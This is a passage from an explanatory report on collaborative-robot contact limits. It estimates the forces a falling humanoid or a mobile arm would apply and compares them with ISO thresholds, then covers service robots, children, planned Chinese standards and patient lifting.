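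1. After it has tipped by 40 degrees, its head is 1.3 m above the floor, about the height of a worker's chest.
2. Its head is then moving at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7 × (1 − cos 40°)), or about 3.4 m/s.
3. The effective mass at the end of such a rod is a third of the total, or 20 kg.
4. With ISO's values for the chest, the collision model gives a force of about 2,000 N.

This is seven times the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the chest. The estimate is rough, because a real humanoid would bend and might catch itself, but better padding is unlikely to close a gap this large. The purpose of the limit still applies, and the obvious way to serve it is to keep people where the robot can't fall on them.

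Stopping the robot can also make a contact more dangerous. A fixed arm can usually stop safely when it detects a contact, but a self-balancing robot, as ISO defines it, could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts the power might therefore make the robot fall after a harmless bump.

### Arms on mobile platforms

An arm on wheels is an easier case because it falls within the definition of an industrial robot, and the limits for contact with a person's hand or forearm are the same whether or not the arm can drive. The hazards of driving are covered in other documents, including an ISO working draft on industrial mobile robots that excludes self-balancing robots.

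The speed calculation does change when the arm is on a moving platform. Suppose the 5.54 kg Panda arm swings towards a worker at 0.5 m/s while its platform drives the same way at 0.8 m/s. The combined speed is 1.3 m/s, and the collision model gives 315 N on a free forearm, just within the limit of 320 N. If the arm's joints are locked, the platform's mass adds to the collision, and with a total of 160 kg the force rises to about 365 N. If the forearm is trapped against a rack, locking the joints raises the force from about 610 N to 3,300 N, compared with a limit of 160 N.

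The surroundings also change as the robot drives. The same movement may hit a person's forearm when it is free in one aisle and when it is trapped in the next, so the integrator has to assess the whole route or keep the robot's arm folded while it drives.

ISO also seems to be separating the limits on what people can tolerate from the type of machine that touches them. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a planned successor to ISO/TS 15066, whose first part will contain biomechanical thresholds for contact with "robots or moving machine parts". Shared thresholds would be easier to reuse for new machines, as long as the machines' designers recalculate the speeds.

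### Children, patients and the public

Prather (2025) argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no single approach to safety can cover all the places where humanoids might work. In a warehouse, the main concerns are stability and lifting. In elder care, they include physical contact and emotional trust, and in public spaces the robot has to cope with unpredictable crowds.

Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. A revision of the 2014 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The 2024 draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact and instability after a collision, and one on mental stress, which the industrial contact limits don't cover. Judging by their titles, none of the draft's annexes lists limits for body regions, so designers of service robots may be tempted to borrow the industrial limits.

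Applying the industrial limits to children would be a mistake, because the Mainz volunteers were all adults. A similar study on children is unlikely, since it would mean pressing metal plungers into them until it hurt. In Kaplow's terms, the cost of writing a rule for children is partly ethical, and more money would not remove that part. The industrial limits can still serve as a warning. A robot that would hurt an adult is clearly too forceful for a child, but one that is safe for an adult may still hurt a child. Only the purpose of the limits and the duty to assess risks apply fully to children.

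China may introduce binding rules sooner. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, describes the industry ministry's plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety and one on ethical design. The plans were open for comment from 3 to 9 December 2026. Any force limit in a mandatory standard would probably be a ceiling, not a default. The planned ethics standard would also require a robot to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, which no force limit could replace.

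In care work, the industrial limits can forbid help that a person needs. A 75 kg patient needs about 736 N of support. If a robot lifted the patient with one arm behind the back and one under each thigh, the limits for lasting contact would allow 210 N on the back and 220 N on each thigh, a total of 650 N. The robot couldn't lift the patient without exceeding a limit, although an ordinary chair supports most of that weight all day without hurting anyone.
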